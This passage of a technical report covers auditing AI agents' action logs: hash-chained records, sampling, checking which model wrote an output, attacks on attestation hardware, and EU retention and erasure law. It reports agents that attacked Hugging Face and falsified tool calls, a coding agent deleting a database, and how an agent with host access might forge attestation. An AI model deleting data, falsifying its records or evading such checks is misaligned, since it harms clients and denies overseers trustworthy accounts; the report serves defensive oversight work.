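Checking a call before it runs also takes time. Nian and colleagues timed Aegis, a program that compares each tool call with a set of rules and keeps a signed, hash-chained record. The check took a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and 99% finished within 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. Over the coding agent's whole run, the checks would add about 14 minutes. These timings exclude the wait for the record to reach a disk or another machine, so full synchronous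 logging would be somewhat slower.

False alarms could easily be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test but also flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the coding agent's run would produce about 1,200 false alarms, and a person who spent one minute on each would need 20 hours. The estimate is rough because it is based on only six flagged calls, but it is still a good reason to reserve human approval for a short list of dangerous commands.

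### Replaying the log or checking one entry

Nian and colleagues define verification cost as the time and computing power needed to check the integrity of the full record. For a log of this size, the auditor has to recompute 100,000 hashes over 51 megabytes and compare the results with the anchored roots. Even at 48 microseconds per entry, the Python prototype's write speed, this takes only about five seconds.

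The bigger obstacle is that the auditor needs the whole log, which may contain other clients' data. An inclusion proof avoids this. With epochs of 100 entries, the operator hands over the entry for call 70,000 and seven hashes, or 736 bytes. The auditor uses them to compute the epoch's Merkle root, hashes that together with the previous epoch's anchored root, and compares the result with the root anchored for this epoch. If they match, nobody has changed the entry since the operator anchored it. The proof doesn't verify the other 99,999 entries, so it can help resolve a dispute about a known action but can't help the auditor find unknown ones.

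Easy checks only help if somebody runs them. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators deposit money that anyone who proves tampering can claim. This would give outsiders a reason to check the logs, but they could only check what the operator lets them see.

### Checking a random sample

A computer can replay the whole log in seconds, so sampling is rarely worthwhile for checking integrity. Sampling is useful for checking whether entries are true, because a person has to compare each one with outside evidence, such as the database server's log. At two minutes per entry, checking the full log would take more than 3,300 hours.

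Suppose a fraction f of the entries is false. One randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − f, and s such entries are all true with probability (1 − f)^s. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1% of entries are false, 299 samples give a 95% chance of finding one, and checking them takes about ten hours. The result is much worse when false entries are rare:

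| False entries among 100,000 | Chance that 299 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 299 |
| 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

The last two sample sizes assume that the auditor never draws the same entry twice, which the formula ignores.

Sampling therefore works well for finding widespread problems. In METR's investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. A random sample of 42 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of these. But an operator that wanted to hide the database deletion would need to falsify only one entry, or perhaps a few, and a sample of 299 would almost certainly miss them.

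The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false entry in the sample. If the check catches only half of them, the auditor needs 598 samples instead of 299. Sampling the log can't reveal an entry that the harness left out, so to look for omissions the auditor should draw the sample from an outside record.

An auditor is more likely to catch clustered false entries by sampling from the whole log than by checking a few complete epochs, although neighbouring entries are easier to read. Suppose a log has 1,000 epochs of 100 entries each, and 100 false entries all sit in one epoch. Three random epochs have a 0.3% chance of including that epoch, while 300 entries drawn at random from the whole log have a 26% chance of including at least one false entry.

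The operator must not be able to predict the sample, or it could falsify only the entries that nobody will check. The auditor can wait until the operator has anchored the whole log and then use the hash of a later Bitcoin block to choose the entries. The operator can't know that hash in advance, and the client can confirm that the auditor didn't choose the entries selectively.

For the coding agent, the auditor could replay the whole chain, compare every destructive command with outside evidence and sample the rest. Destructive commands are easier to find if the log has separate fields for them. In one test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search of the plain log for rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy field in the structured log returned only the relevant entry. The team planted the failure and wrote the queries itself, so real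 searches will be messier. The harness might also have labelled a destructive command as harmless, so the auditor should check these labels in the random sample.

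## Proving that a logged output came from the named model

A log entry may record that model X replied to a conversation with a call to drop the client's database. The auditor can replay the hash chain, check every signature and match the anchored root without learning whether model X wrote that reply. The operator may have run a cheaper model and logged it as model X, or the harness may have edited the reply before sealing it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service, which passes requests on to other companies' models, could swap the model to save money, and that an attacker could alter the text on its way out.

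Whether the logged output came from the named model affects who is to blame. If the contract promised model X and a smaller model deleted the database, the operator broke the contract. If model X never proposed the deletion, the operator can't blame the model. The auditor may also want to know whether outside evaluations of model X apply to this run, since a modified version could behave differently. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about verifying AI systems, gives this as a reason for proving which version of a model is running and judges the task feasible with current methods.

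A model can also differ from its label by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions an evaluation of companies serving Kimi K2 in which some vendors' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version.

For an auditor who trusts the model provider, the provider's own copy of an output would largely be enough to show that the named model produced it. Without that copy, the auditor can run the model again, rely on hardware that reports what it ran, or ask for a mathematical proof.

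### Running the model again

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, and software then picks one, partly at random. The random numbers come from a seed, so the same model with the same input, settings and seed should produce the same reply.

Rerunning a model on the same prompt often doesn't reproduce the logged output, because computers round their results. Adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on the chip and on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that sent one prompt to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different replies. An auditor who required an exact match would accuse many honest operators.

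Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each logged token is from the one the auditor's copy of the model would have picked:

1. The auditor feeds the model the whole conversation, including the logged reply. The model can process all the tokens at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing them one by one, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).
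2. At each position, the software computes a total for every token: its score, plus the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) times a random number from the seed.
3. It subtracts the logged token's total from the highest total. The gap is zero if the logged token is the one the model would have picked.
4. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with honest runs.

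If "list" has a total of 14.20 at the start of the disputed command and "drop" has 14.19, rounding could easily reverse their order, so a logged "drop" is not evidence of tampering. If "drop" has a total of 6.50 instead, rounding is very unlikely to explain why it was logged.

In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, the standard test couldn't reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on one of the three models. Using the same chip and software as the provider solved this, so the harness should log the chip, software and seed.

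A single tool call may contain only 20 or 30 tokens, so rerunning call 70,000 alone probably wouldn't expose a slightly compressed model. The auditor would also need to rerun some neighbouring calls. An invented command should be easier to detect, because a few of its tokens are likely to have very large gaps.

An operator that controls the seed can also cheat by rerunning the model with new seeds until it gives the reply the operator wants. If the model proposes a deletion once in 1,000 attempts, the operator needs about 1,000 seeds on average to get a genuine reply that proposes one. The client can prevent this by choosing a random number before the run and requiring the harness to derive every seed from it. The operator could still reword the prompt and try again, unless an outside party has already recorded the prompt.

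*TOPLOC* (2025) fingerprints the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. The fingerprints use 258 bytes per 32 tokens. If the coding agent wrote 100 tokens per call, they would total about 81 megabytes, more than the log itself. In *TOPLOC*'s tests, the method detected changes to the model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold for all models misses compressed versions, although a threshold fitted to the model can detect 4-bit compression from the same fingerprints.

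A more serious problem with using fingerprints to settle a disputed log entry is that they don't show whether the model chose the words. A dishonest operator can write "drop database clients" itself, run model X over the text and store the activations. The fingerprint will match because model X did process those words. Token-DiFR also checks whether the model chose them, provided that the operator didn't control the seed.

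Anyone can rerun an open-weight model, because its weights (the numbers that define it) are public. With a closed model, the auditor has to rely on the provider or on someone the provider gives access to. The auditor also needs the full conversation, so the operator has to keep it. If the provider deletes an old model before a case reaches court, nobody can rerun it.

### Hardware that reports what it ran

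A trusted execution environment runs a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program it loaded. To tie a logged reply to a model, this could work as follows:

1. The processor hashes the program as it loads it. This hash is the measurement.
2. The program hashes the model's weights and stops if they don't match the hash written into its own code.
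3. The program creates a signing key inside the protected memory. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the matching public key.
4. The program signs each reply together with a hash of its input.
5. The auditor checks that the processor's key comes from the manufacturer, that the measurement matches the published program, and that the program's key signed the reply.

This method runs the model only once, so it takes much less computation than a mathematical proof. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related use, in which customers' data is readable only on servers verified as trustworthy. However, the method needs particular chips. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

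The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protecting whole virtual machines, this means trusting that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys secure and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws. An attestation shows only which code the processor loaded, and that code may have bugs. If the attested harness dropped replies that contain several tool calls, as SWE-agent does, the attestation would be valid but the log would still have gaps.

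Attestation can help show that a log is complete if the attested program is a gateway. Suppose the client's database accepts commands only from a gateway whose published code stores every command before forwarding it. To leave the deletion out of the log, the operator would have to run different code, which would change the measurement. The machine's owner can still delete the stored log or restore an old copy, so the gateway should number its entries and send checkpoints to the client.

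The database must also confirm that it is talking to the gateway. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the web's usual encryption. An attacker could let a client verify a genuine server but divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The client should therefore register a specific gateway's key in advance rather than accept any machine that presents a valid attestation.

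### Attacks on attestation in 2025 and 2026

Two attacks in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes both to memory encryption that, under a given key, always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. TEE.fail infers secrets from the resulting patterns in the encrypted traffic. Battering RAM maps several addresses to one physical location, so that data from one address appears at another.

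AMD's firmware now checks for such overlapping addresses when a machine starts, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack. It uses an interposer that discards selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot tell that it is out of date. The device is cheap and takes minutes to install. On Intel's version of the technology, it let the researchers forge attestation reports.

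Interposers require physical access to the machine, which is hard for an outsider to get in a well-guarded cloud data centre. In the database dispute, however, the suspect is the operator, which has that access if it owns the machine. An attested harness is therefore much better evidence when it runs in the data centre of a company with no interest in the dispute.

Two other attacks from 2026 need no hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret that AMD's first generation of these processors uses to derive its attestation keys, and anyone with that secret could sign false reports. *Mior* (2026) redirects the reads and writes of AMD's security processor to a device that the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but the memory protection is never set up, so whoever runs the host can change the protected program or forge valid reports. An AI agent that gained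 administrator rights on the host might be able to use such attacks, though it couldn't use an interposer.

AMD's reports also carry elliptic-curve signatures, so the weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may affect them. Anchoring each report on the day of the run guards against later forgeries.

### Mathematical proofs

A proof of inference lets the auditor check a model's arithmetic without repeating it or having the weights. An old method for checking matrix multiplication shows roughly how this is possible. A language model's work is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinarily takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed result C, the auditor picks a random column of numbers r and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes only three million. If C is wrong, the two almost certainly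 differ. In arithmetic modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong table passes with a probability of at most about one in two billion.

Modern proof systems extend this idea to the whole model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a Merkle root. For each proof, it also commits to the intermediate values. Hashes of those commitments determine the random challenges, so the provider can't choose easy ones. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights, so companies can keep them secret.

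FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has proved replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters (individual weights) that uses about 17 billion of them per token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

- One H100 graphics processor proves about 110 tokens per second.
- A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.
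- The provider needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, which then covers about 16 million requests.
- Proving takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that before FlashProve, only one system had proved replies from this model, and it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds.

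FlashProve is fast, but by default each proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the preceding text. For call 70,000, that might show that the model would begin a tool call, but not which command it would write. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and that it accepts a reply someone has cut short as a complete, shorter reply.

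Sable, Solberg's own system, proves every token of a reply, where the reply stops, and the random choices, whose seed depends on a number from the client. On one graphics processor, it proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and takes up about 141 megabytes.

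If each of the coding agent's calls involved 4,096 tokens, proving all of them would take one processor 107 days, cost $6,400 and fill 14 terabytes. Proving 20 destructive calls would take half an hour, cost $1.28 and fill less than 3 gigabytes. The operator could also wait for a complaint and prove only the disputed call, as long as it had kept the input and committed to the weights, the seed and the log beforehand.

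Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, and the coding agent makes five times as many calls. For now, the system suits open-weight models and auditors who are allowed to see the weights.

Both systems also prove outputs from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is too irregular to prove exactly. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in one test, and scores 81.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. The operator therefore has to run the whole-number version from the start, because a proof made after a dispute can't be expected to match output from the ordinary model.

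### Cheaper proofs that check a sample

FlashProve-Next, an independent project despite its name, avoids this problem by proving replies from an unmodified model. The provider commits to the whole computation, and the proof then checks random pieces of it, allowing for rounding in each. The default settings are designed to catch a provider that falsifies at least half of the computation or half of the tokens. Each check misses such a provider with a probability of at most one half, so 105 checks all miss with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would still succeed with a probability of at most about 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion.

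Detection is not guaranteed below that threshold. Song states that a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer who wants to know whether a cheaper model is producing the replies, but it doesn't protect against a harness that changes "list" to "drop". Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073, and one changed word in a long reply is still well below it.

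*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that also reveals only part of each computation. Committing to all the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, an older system that proves the whole computation, took 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B. Such checks make sense for routine monitoring, with a full proof or a rerun for the few disputed entries.

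| Method | What the auditor trusts | Extra cost over plain inference | Delay | Forgeries left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation with seeds | Whoever reruns the model | Storing the inputs, plus one pass over each conversation checked | None for the agent; the check can come later | Small changes in short replies; retries, if the operator picks the seed |
| Activation fingerprints | Whoever reruns the model | About 8 bytes per token, plus the rerun | None for the agent; the check can come later | Any text that the operator ran through the right model |
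| Attested hardware | The chip's maker and whoever controls the machine | Low compared with a full proof | Very little | Forged reports; bugs in the attested program |
| Full proof (Sable) | The mathematics and the checking program | 41 to 50 times the running time | 1.5 to 7 minutes per proof | Retries with a reworded prompt |
| FlashProve, default setting | The mathematics and the checking program | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time | About 4 minutes for a batch of 24 | Changes to tokens it doesn't check; shortened replies |
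| Sampled proof (FlashProve-Next) | The mathematics and the checking program | 450 seconds of GPU time in a test on a very small model | Minutes, after the reply | Changes below the threshold |

The checking program may also have errors. FlashProve's team proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean that agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

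### Genuine outputs from misled or unsafe models

A full proof that model X wrote the call to drop the database would be valid even if the harness had told the model about an approval that nobody gave, so the auditor still needs an independent record of approvals.

The same applies to anything the model reads through its tools. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from what the system proves. A program can at best confirm where data came from. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a trusted computer can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining.

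A proof also covers only the model's text, so the auditor still needs the database's log to find out which command ran. The proof doesn't show that the text is true either. It can confirm that model X wrote "I have made a backup" even if no backup exists.

None of these methods shows that model X was safe to use. Constantin mentions that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were running approved models. That would stop a provider from getting one model approved and secretly running another. The regulator would still have to test the approved model to find out whether it tends to delete databases.

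## Keeping, disclosing and erasing records under the law

An auditor can check a log entry only if the operator still has it. In Europe, the AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, but data protection law gives people a right to have data about them erased.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts. A coding agent that maintains a client's database probably falls outside both, so any duty to log its actions would have to come from the contract with the client.

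| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers, who develop the system and put it on the market | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers, who use the system | The same as Article 19 |

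The European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which leaves most of the detail open. The one specific list of what logs must contain, in *Article 12 record keeping*, applies to remote biometric identification. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match and who verified the results.

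Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection. A text file that the operator can edit might therefore satisfy it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist interference by unauthorised third parties, which may extend to their logs, but an operator that edits its own log is not a third party.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* is short if a dispute arises. A client who notices missing data in the seventh month may find that the operator has lawfully deleted the log. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, financial institutions keep their logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. Those rules often set longer periods.

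None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for Annex I products. It leaves the wording of the three logging articles alone but changes which systems they reach:

- A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.
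- The Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 for Annex I products if other EU law gives equivalent protection. This power does not extend to the deployer's duty in Article 26.
- Machinery gets its own rules under a separate regulation.

The exemption for older systems could matter a great deal for agents, whose operators often replace the underlying model. The regulation does not settle whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design.

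The same regulation gives the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can copy a company's records, seal them during an inspection and order the company to retain data. It can impose fines up to five years after an infringement, but the minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, so the evidence may be gone before the AI Office orders the company to retain it.

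### Standards, drafts and an older rule

Technical standards could specify what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that also covers transparency and human oversight. According to Zhao, guidance on logging was still in preparation in September 2026, and the European Union cited the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the duties. The European standard may matter more, because the law presumes that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal.

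The IETF's drafts are more explicit about tampering. AIMS, a working-group draft on agent identity, requires audit records to be tamper-evident. But Zhao notes that its seven minimum fields omit the arguments that determine an action's effect, so a log could meet the minimum and record a deletion without naming the database. NIST's draft AI 300-1 covers documenting datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. Internet drafts create no legal duty, though a client could write their requirements into a contract.

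*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a full log format with a hash chain, optional signatures and a recommended retention period of 12 months for high-risk systems. It is an individual's draft rather than a working group's, and the March version was due to expire on September 29. It is also unreliable on the AI Act, since it gives the old August 2026 date and cites Article 12 for the six-month minimum retention period, which is in Article 19.

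US securities law has dealt with the same problem for much longer. From 1997, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers that kept electronic records to store them in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2022 the SEC amended the rule to also allow systems that permit changes, if they keep a complete, time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, identify who made each one where applicable, and can recreate the original record.

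If this rule applied to the coding agent's operator, write-once storage would prevent the operator from changing "drop database" to "read database", while an audit trail would have to preserve both versions. Both options are far more specific than Article 12. However, the broker runs the audit trail itself, so a client who suspected the broker would still want a checkpoint held elsewhere. Under either option, a broker can destroy its discs once the retention period is over, whereas nobody can destroy a public blockchain.

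### Personal data in a permanent record

The coding agent's log is likely to contain a lot of personal data, because the approval field names a person and a logged query may include details of the client's customers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), those people can ask the operator to erase their data, and the operator must delete it even without a request once it no longer serves a purpose. The GDPR makes exceptions for data that the operator has a legal duty to keep or needs for legal claims. The operator could therefore keep entry 70,000 while the dispute lasts, but it would struggle to justify keeping customers' details from thousands of unrelated entries indefinitely.

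The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed the conflict with permanent ledgers in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (July 2026). The guidelines reject technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. If the designers did not provide for deletion, compliance may require deleting the whole blockchain. Personal data should stay off a blockchain unless its purpose justifies keeping it for the ledger's entire life, or the operator can effectively prevent anyone from identifying the people concerned.

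The EDPB also tells organisations to favour permissioned ledgers, where it is clearer who is responsible. Some respondents to its consultation claimed that the guidelines ban public blockchains. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) classed such claims as general opinions unrelated to the guidelines' substance.

The preference for permissioned ledgers has a drawback for audit logs, because members who can agree to delete a customer's address can also agree to delete evidence against one of themselves. The EDPB recommends looking at other tools if a project doesn't need a blockchain's strong integrity, and the witnesses and client-held checkpoints described earlier are often sufficient.

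Correcting a record is easier than erasing it, because an operator can sometimes leave the wrong entry in place and add a later one that cancels it, as an accountant would.

### Keeping content off the ledger

The usual response is to store the entries where they can be deleted and make only a fingerprint permanent. How well this works depends on the fingerprint.

| What becomes permanent | What the operator destroys to erase an entry | What can go wrong |
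|---|---|---|
| The entry in plain text | The ledger itself, or every copy of the block | Some copies survive |
| The encrypted entry | Every copy of its key, and any key that can recreate it | Somebody kept the key, or later breaks the encryption |
| A plain hash | The entry | Anyone can test guesses against the hash |
| A salted hash | The entry and its salt | Somebody kept the salt, or it was too short |
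| A perfectly hiding commitment | The entry and its random value | Somebody kept the random value |

A plain hash hides a short text poorly. If a company has 200 employees and a log holds the hash of an approver's email address, a laptop can hash all 200 addresses and find the match in under a second. Sharif's draft replaces commands, inputs and outputs with plain hashes to protect privacy. In its sample log, the hash of a payment's details begins d4735e3a, which is the hash of the text "2", evidently a placeholder. Anyone who has seen that hash before can recognise it.

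An operator can prevent others from guessing an entry from its hash by adding a long enough salt, a secret random value, to each entry before hashing it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers unsalted hashes generally insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain. Its advice on salted and keyed hashes isn't entirely consistent, since one passage accepts a keyed hash as proof that data existed, while another advises against recording hashed personal data on a blockchain at all.

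The guidelines are most favourable to perfectly hiding commitments, in which every possible entry matches the published value for some choice of the random number. Once the operator has destroyed that number and the entry, even unlimited computing power can't recover the entry. But a perfectly hiding commitment can't also be perfectly binding. The best-known type, the Pedersen commitment, often relies on elliptic curves to stop its maker from later claiming to have committed to a different entry. If the weakness that AI researchers found in 2026 breaks those curves, the operator might be able to pass off "read database" as the entry it committed to. A salted SHA-256 hash avoids that risk, so it may suit an audit log better, even though it hides the data slightly less well.

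Erasure can also break the hash chain. Sharif proposes replacing an erased entry with a tombstone, a record of the deletion, its date and the reason. The tombstone's hash does not match the one stored in the next entry, so the tombstone also stores the original hash, and the verification program accepts the break.

This creates two problems. First, somebody who knows roughly what the agent was doing could rebuild the erased entry, hash it and see whether the result matches the original hash. The content would be hard to guess this way if the entry's random identifier, timestamp and link to the previous entry were erased too, but the tombstone keeps them. Second, an operator could replace entry 70,000 with a tombstone and claim that the GDPR required it. To prevent this, the client could require notice before the operator erases any record of a destructive command, and an outside party could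 countersign the reason.

### Destroying the right key

Encryption lets an operator erase an entry without changing the log. The operator encrypts each entry with a separate key and destroys that key to erase the entry. The log still holds the encrypted text, but nobody can read it.

The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues shows how this can fail. To avoid storing a separate key for every entry, it calculates them from a single master key using HKDF, a standard function that turns one key into many:

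1. The master key and the epoch's number give the epoch key.
2. The epoch key and the entry's identifier give the entry key.

The function always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose a toy version adds the entry's number to the epoch key, multiplies the result by 31 and keeps the last three digits. With an epoch key of 412, entry 7 gives (412 + 7) × 31 = 12,989, so its key is 989. Even if the operator deletes 989 from every disk it owns, anyone who still has 412 can recompute it.

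Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore warn that the operator has to destroy or replace the epoch's key material and not just the entry key. The same reasoning applies one level up, because the master key can recreate the epoch key. To erase only entry 70,000, which is in epoch 700, the operator would have to do the following:

1. Calculate and save the keys of the other 99 entries in epoch 700.
2. Calculate and save the other 999 epoch keys.
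3. Destroy the master key, the key for epoch 700 and the key for entry 70,000, including all backups.

The 1,098 saved keys take up only about 35 kilobytes, so the hard part is finding every copy of the old ones. A simpler design would give each entry an independent random key. These keys would take up 3.2 megabytes for the coding agent's whole run, and the operator could destroy one without affecting the rest. They would have to be kept off write-once storage, because the operator could never destroy them there.

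Even if a key is properly destroyed, some information may remain. In this recorder, the permanent structure includes a hash of each entry's unencrypted content, and the published design mentions no salt. If the content is predictable, somebody could still confirm a guess at it after the key is destroyed. Adding a random value to the content before hashing and encrypting it would prevent this, but it wouldn't hide the tool's name and the time, which also stay readable.

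### Disclosing three entries out of a thousand

Separate keys also let an operator show an auditor part of a log. Suppose the auditor wants three entries out of a thousand: the request for approval, the reply and the deletion. The operator hands over the three encrypted entries, their keys and their inclusion proofs. The auditor decrypts each entry, checks that its content matches the hash in the log, and checks the inclusion proof against the anchored root. HKDF is one-way, so the three keys reveal neither the epoch key nor the keys of the other 997 entries.

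The auditor should choose the three entries, because an operator could disclose an approval and leave out the message that withdrew it a minute later. Tool names and times are readable without a key, so the operator can provide them for all thousand entries and let the auditor pick, although they are only a rough guide.

This protection works only while the operator can choose which keys to hand over. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a subpoena for the epoch key would expose every entry in that epoch (100 in their tests). The master key would open all 100,000. Independent keys would make it easier to comply with a narrow order, but a court could still demand all of them. Future systems might use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an entry complied with a policy without revealing the entry. Such proofs would help an operator persuade a court to ask for less, though they wouldn't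 stop the court from ordering the full text.

The operator can't be forced to reveal what it has already erased, which is a good reason to delete customers' data on a regular schedule. But if it destroys keys after the client complains, a court can penalise it for destroying evidence.

### Where the law is unsettled

The AI Act and the GDPR each defer to the other on how long to keep a log. Article 19 of the AI Act sets a minimum of six months unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR exempts data from erasure when a legal duty requires keeping it. If somebody named in a high-risk system's log asks for erasure in the third month, the operator probably has a good reason to refuse, but it is less clear whether it must keep the name or only the rest of the entry. The European Union's 2026 changes confirm that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, but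 they don't settle whether the name must be kept.

Destroying an encryption key may not count as erasure. The EDPB treats encrypted data as personal data and warns that any encryption will eventually become obsolete if the ledger lasts indefinitely. It also accepts that an operator can meet an erasure request by making the data effectively anonymous. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether key destruction satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and what the remaining metadata reveals.

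It is unclear whether an anchored root is personal data. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. By that reasoning, a root on Ethereum could be personal data for the operator, which holds the entries, but not for a stranger who sees only 32 bytes. The EDPB's final guidelines came out ten months later and, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, changed very little from the 2025 draft. They still describe salted hashes as personal data and don't explain how the ruling affects them. If a court takes this stricter view, an operator that anchored only the roots of salted entries can at least delete the entries and salts, which it couldn't do if it had put the entries themselves on a public blockchain.

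## Checking a log after an incident

The client has complained about its deleted database, and the auditor now has the operator's log. Replaying the hashes takes only seconds, but the steps below start with agreeing on what the log is supposed to prove. Without that agreement, the operator can reinterpret its own promise once it knows what the records contain.

| Step | What failure looks like | Innocent causes that resemble tampering |
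|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | The claim changes meaning after somebody has read the records | The approval rule really did change during the run |
| 2. Get checkpoints from someone other than the operator | No outside copy exists, or its root differs from the operator's | An outage delayed anchoring; the checkpoint belongs to another log |
| 3. Verify the seals and consistency | A hash, signature or proof doesn't match | A hardware fault; a new log format |
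| 4. Compare with independent records in both directions | One record contains an action that another lacks | Inaccurate clocks; automatic retries; a shared account |
| 5. Read the content | Entries contradict one another or break the policy | A crash or restart removed the entries in between |
| 6. Report what stays unknown | The verdict conceals a missing record | A routine migration lost the record |

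### Fixing the claim

The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague for an auditor to check. Zhao requires a claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict from those records. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

The coding agent's operator says a person approves every destructive command. A version the auditor can check might read: "Before each destructive command that the agent ran on the client's database during the 28-hour run, a signed-in person approved that exact command through the authorization server, as version 4 of the approval rule requires." The parties also need a list of which commands count as destructive. Zhao advises auditors to agree with the operator on the decision rule before examining any records. In a dispute, the client should agree to it too.

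### Diagnosing a failed check

The auditor should get checkpoints from the client, a witness or a public ledger. Without a checkpoint from one of these sources, a successful check shows only that the operator's copy of the log is consistent with itself.

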